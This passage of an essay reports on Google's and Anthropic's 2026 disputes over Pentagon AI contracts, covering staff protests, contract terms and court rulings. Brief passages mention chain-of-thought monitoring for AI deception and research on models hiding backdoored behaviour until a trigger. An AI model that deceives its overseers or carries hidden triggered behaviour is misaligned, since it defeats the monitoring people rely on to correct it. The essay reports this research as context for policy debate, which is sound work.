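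Google said that it would provide access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Some managers told staff that this was reassuring. Turner argues in his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), that API access makes little difference, because the military would not send classified requests to Google's own computers. He guesses that the model runs on servers inside a sealed government network, where Google can't see what it does.

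Turner thinks this also creates a safety problem, whatever the military's intentions. One of the best ways to catch an AI system deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's specialists could not read it on a sealed network, so the military would need to train its own people to do so.

### Turner's attempt to change the contract

Turner spent two months trying to stop the agreement. He doubted that another mass petition would work and thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers left. He believed a few people mattered much more, especially Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project.

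In late February Turner organised a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. In March Dean and 17 others at DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Senior managers repeatedly assured Turner that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract that would allow uses such as missile defence but rule out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-member body, with two seats for Google's cloud division, would review contracts and could delay a deal by at most 10 days. Google's leaders could overrule it but would have to disclose that in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who passed him on to more junior colleagues. Those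 colleagues liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed a few weeks later. Turner learned of it from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. and left the company on 9 June.

This account gives only Turner's side. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but he can't know what Dean said in private. Dean had left Google by early August, and Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the contract.

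### The staff response in 2018 and 2026

A letter from Google staff asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work appeared on the day Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that the signers warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* counted more than 560 signatures that day, and the anonymous researcher told Beatrice Nolan a week later that about 1,000 people had signed. The table compares the response with 2018. The percentages assume that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in 2018 and about 190,000 in 2026.

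| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | About 1,000 after a week |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | Just under 5% | About 0.5% |
| Resignations | About 12 | At least 4 known publicly |
| What Google did | Let the contract end and published its pledges | Kept the contract |

The four are Turner; René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security; and two DeepMind researchers who resigned in October, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass". Others may have left quietly. The Maven petition also had longer to collect signatures, so the difference in support may be smaller than it appears in the table.

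The employees had some effect. Turner cites a New York Times report from March that Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and because some of its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. He also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. So Google still turns down some weapons work. A review can judge a drone contract by its purpose, but under an "any lawful use" clause Google may never learn the purpose.

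### Why employees had less influence

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened technology workers. Her explanation is plausible for Google as a whole, which announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. People who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a protest, and a company planning to cut staff has less reason to worry if some leave. The explanation is weaker for DeepMind, where employees told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that the laboratory had not laid anyone off in years because its researchers are hard to replace.

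Google also made it harder for employees to organise. According to Laura Nolan, the company responded to the Maven protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some employees had not heard about the 2026 letter, and Google never announced the agreement to them. This probably reduced the number of signatures, but Turner still collected 250 in a day or two. Google's leaders also knew what those employees thought two months before signing the agreement. Restricted communication therefore explains the size of the protest better than Google's decision to ignore it.

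OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did so later. If Google had refused, the military could have used another company's model, so Google would have lost the work, like the careful firm in the two-firm example, and protected few people. But Google gave up Maven in 2018 even though it had willing rivals then too. According to an open letter quoted by Fortune (2018), Microsoft and Amazon already had similar military contracts.

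The threat of government reprisal was new. The contract was worth only $200 million, less than five hours' revenue for Alphabet, which takes in about $400 billion a year. Being labelled a supply chain risk could have cost far more by driving away other customers. Google was also fighting the Justice Department over its monopolies in search and advertising. In a memo to senior colleagues, Turner listed that fight and Google's many government contracts among his reasons for expecting the company to give in.

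Fear of reprisal probably best explains the terms Google accepted in April 2026, though no public document shows that it was the deciding factor. It can't explain the whole change, because Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021 and removed its pledges a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. By 2026 Google's leaders wanted more military work, so employees who objected could no longer appeal to a policy their leaders shared. The timing also made the employees' task harder, because Google would have had to go back on an agreement it had just signed, whereas in 2018 it could satisfy the protesters by letting a contract run out.

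### Google's case for the agreement

Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it was proud to be among the leading AI laboratories and technology companies that support national security.

The best argument for its position is that voters choose the government that runs the armed forces, and Congress and the courts can restrain it. Nobody elected Pichai or Google's engineers, as Friedman would have pointed out. A company that refuses lawful defence work because its staff dislike the current president is making a political decision, and people who voted for that president might reasonably resent it.

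But a single supplier that sets conditions doesn't overrule the government, which can buy from someone else. The argument that suppliers are overruling the government is stronger if every capable supplier sets the same conditions. Democratic control also works only if legislators make the rules, and Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. Many of the people a weapon might harm live in other countries and can't vote in American elections.

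Google's second argument is that democracies need good AI to defend themselves against authoritarian states, which will build military AI whatever Google does. Turner accepts this for the sake of argument and replies that Google could have supplied the military while ruling out the worst uses. But he concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. Google probably had to choose between signing and walking away, and someone who thinks the American military urgently needs the best models could defend signing. That defense would not explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI appears to have obtained.

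A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That commitment is much narrower than the 2018 pledge, which covered weapons under full human control and surveillance of people in any country. Turner regrets that his petition to Dean asked to protect only Americans from surveillance.

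### Liguori and the lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She learned more about Nimbus while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that when she posted news articles containing the word "genocide" in internal channels, the company deleted the posts for breaking its rules on aggressive language.

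Liguori stopped work the day after the Pentagon agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October 2026. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Her contract barred her from ever criticising Google. She spoke to reporters anyway, and other British employees then found the same clause in their contracts. Some worried that it could stop them from warning the public about dangerous AI. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says, but a former employee may not know in advance whether a particular criticism qualifies.

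In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised Google. Google had also removed the lifelong restriction from new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but existing contracts still contained it. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December Google was considering amending those too.

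Google quickly backed down over a contract term that was embarrassing to defend and brought in no revenue, as OpenAI did over its exit agreements in 2024. The concession makes it easier for the next employee to speak out, but it did not change the Pentagon agreement or Nimbus.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

DeepMind's employees in Britain also asked management on 5 May 2026 to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, seeking a kind of power that a petition lacks. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) reports that 98 percent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted supported the request. These voters had already joined a union, so the result is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, is also supporting an engineer who says Google dismissed them for opposing its work with Israel.

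Organisers suggested "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. One employee told Fortune (2026) that the union might help Google's leaders "grow a spine" and defend the values they had publicly endorsed.

Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, estimates that about 1,000 people would be eligible for membership; Steinhorn puts the figure at 1,200. A union official said management had treated the talks as "box-ticking". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

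A new British law gives union organisers a right to enter workplaces. As a result, Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

Even if the unions win the ballot, they may not get a say over military work. They want employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, but management argues that it would have to negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports management's position. When the committee orders a company to recognise a union, the company must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays but can decline to discuss anything else. A strike over military contracts might also lack legal protection, since the law protects strikes about working conditions but not purely political ones.

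## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

Anthropic refused an "any lawful use" clause two months before Google accepted one. The defence secretary had already warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of the consequences of refusing, and the government then tried to impose them. Few other AI companies have kept a limit on their products while facing losses on this scale.

### Two limits and a deadline

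American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. The fullest public record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. By January 2026 Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

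These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor or a leak.

For a long time the Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's restrictions. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new Pentagon platform for AI tools, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

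Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The weapons limit was therefore a judgement about current technology and might not have been permanent.

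Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

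On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations followed in early March, under two separate laws. The table shows the status of each penalty as of late November.

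| Penalty | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban | Every federal agency | Lin has blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any company that does business with the military, even for unrelated work | Lin has blocked it, and the government concedes that no law authorised it |
| Designation under a procurement law dating from 2010 | The Pentagon's national security systems | Lin has set it aside |
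| Designation under a 2018 law | The Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | In force |

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most dangerous to Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the military. If they had taken the order literally, Anthropic might have been unable to run its models.

### What the refusal put at risk

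The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue run rate that Anthropic announced in February.

The penalties put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated that, if they took full effect, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been a seventh of its annual revenue at February's rate. Anthropic made the estimate while suing over the damage, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

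Lin suspended most of the penalties on 26 March while the case continued. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, and on 8 April a federal appeals court refused to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the weeks before Lin acted, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The figure in Lin's order is a forecast of what the full penalties would do, so it does not show that Anthropic has already lost that much.

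The government also narrowed its position in court. The Justice Department said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This removed much of the threat in Hegseth's announcement, but customers did not know that in the first days after he made it.

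### Growth after the refusal

Anthropic kept growing. It reported that its annual revenue rate had passed $30 billion by early April, more than double the February figure. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February. When it listed its shares on 19 November, their first-day closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

These figures can't show that the refusal brought Anthropic as much revenue as it cost. Revenue had already risen by more than half between the end of 2025 and mid-February, largely because businesses were buying the company's coding tools. The government cited the later growth in court as evidence that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the penalties by then. For the same reason, the growth is poor evidence that a company can safely defy the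 Pentagon.

Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, the day after the deadline. Anthropic said that it was breaking its record for daily sign-ups, that free users had increased by more than 60 percent since January, and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year. The timing makes it very likely that the dispute brought in many of the new users, but the last two figures also include people who joined earlier, some perhaps because of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement on 8 February.

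The share listing shows that investors were willing to buy a company that the Pentagon still officially called a risk. We don't know what they would have paid if Anthropic had signed. The company would have kept its military business but might have lost some customers and researchers who admired the refusal.

### How OpenAI and xAI responded

Axios reported in February, before Anthropic's deadline, that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard and agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems for any lawful purpose.

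OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the Pentagon shared OpenAI's principles of prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said it had fixed those standards as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen them later. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances.

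In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. Many of OpenAI's customers had similar doubts. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, and a one-day change does not show how many people left for good.

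Some of OpenAI's staff objected too. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

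Altman admitted within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the models without a further change to the contract.

This is evidence that customers and staff can improve a company's conduct quickly. The word "intentionally" leaves room for accidental surveillance of Americans, and outsiders have seen only parts of the contract. Still, the Pentagon agreed to a written limit on surveillance with OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. It may have accepted the limit more readily from OpenAI because the company had agreed to the principle of all lawful uses and presented its limits as consistent with existing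 law.

### Whether the military went without anything

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He was largely right. Google signed in April on terms that appear weaker than OpenAI's, so the improvement in OpenAI's contract did not become an industry standard.

Replacing Claude took time, however. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The military therefore kept using a supposed security risk for about half a year. This delay was the main practical difficulty for the Pentagon, and the government had chosen it by ending the relationship so abruptly.

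Officials also kept trying to get Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Anthropic could bargain partly because the government wanted its technology, and a supplier with an ordinary product would have been less likely to survive the same dispute.

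The refusal did not stop the military from obtaining a model for either restricted use. The Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude for them, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have changed little at first, though they might have mattered under a later secretary or when autonomous weapons improved.

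The affair also changed the incentives for other suppliers. In the two-firm example, a charge on the fast firm makes caution profitable. Here the government penalized the company that kept its limits, and its rivals gained the work. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June also required suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on.

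### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because cases under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Lin in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
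| Whose actions create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, taking data or other manipulation |
| Does the law cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, it could respond afterwards |

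Lin found that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. The government had based its case on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it lacked the access to do this, and later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with future versions.

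The worry is reasonable in principle, but it applies to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can hide harmful behaviour until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may not remove it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

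The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority relied on ordinary meanings, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On this reading, the law can cover a supplier that has no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever.

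Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, because "manipulate" appears alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her objection is persuasive, because under the majority's definitions almost any AI developer manipulates its product, and almost any limit on use denies something. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements about the law point to a different kind of threat.

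The wording of the laws explains only part of the conflict between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it disagreed with her about why the government acted. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and first mentioned a supply chain risk after the argument became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

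Both explanations may be partly right. The Pentagon's earlier tolerance is weaker evidence than Lin suggests, because the department did not insist on all lawful uses until autumn 2025, and it might have dropped Anthropic as a supplier even if Amodei had kept quiet. But a disagreement over terms does not explain why Trump banned Claude at agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying it for unrelated work. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for those two orders, which were not before the D.C. Circuit.

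On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic can work with civilian agencies, and contractors can use Claude outside their Pentagon work, but the Pentagon still excludes Anthropic from its own contracts.

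### Who should limit military use

The government's best argument is that Anthropic's limits could make its AI unreliable in an emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. People can also disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance or when a weapon becomes autonomous, and if the company's interpretation prevails, unelected executives decide what soldiers may do in a war.

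The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, Claude did raise some real concerns about reliability as a supplier, but the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

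Anthropic can answer that it did not control military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and the company had no technical means of stopping a military decision. It also knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. An aircraft maker that tells an air force how much weight a plane can carry is not usually seen as vetoing its strategy.

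The comparison is limited because an air force can overload a plane at its own risk, whereas Anthropic's terms prohibited the use altogether. One reason to prohibit the use rather than only warn against it is that if an autonomous weapon selects the wrong target, the people it kills never agreed to the risk.

Surveillance is a different problem, because a perfectly reliable model would be more dangerous in the hands of an abusive government. Congress could close the legal gap that Amodei described, and the change would apply to every supplier. Until it does, one company's refusal gives Americans only a little protection.

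The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Amodei, Lin and the America First Policy Institute all accept that a company may decline the work and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. The harder question is whether the government may punish a company beyond ending its contract. If it can, the market no longer gives a company a free choice between keeping its principles and taking the business, and the public learns less about which limits the company believes are necessary.

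### The military work Anthropic had accepted

Opponents of military AI point out how little Anthropic refused. It had let the armed forces use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, and during the negotiations it offered to drop most of its other restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record linked Anthropic's technology to the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

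The limits also left out many of the people military AI could harm. Anthropic would not help with mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms did not protect people in other countries from it. The terms also allowed Claude to help choose targets as long as a person stayed sufficiently involved. Google's 2018 pledge was much broader. Anthropic's limits were a minimum when judged by what the affected public, including foreigners, would accept.

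The critics are right about this, but that does not mean the refusal was for show. A company that wanted only good publicity could have accepted wording like OpenAI's and kept its contract. Anthropic held to its two limits after a specific threat to its wider business, and it could not have known that a judge would suspend most of the penalties within a month.

Anthropic's principles and interests partly overlapped. Many of its researchers had joined because of its reputation for caution, and the company told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But it was more flexible about its commitment to pause, which could have stopped its main work. A revised safety policy without that commitment took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum.
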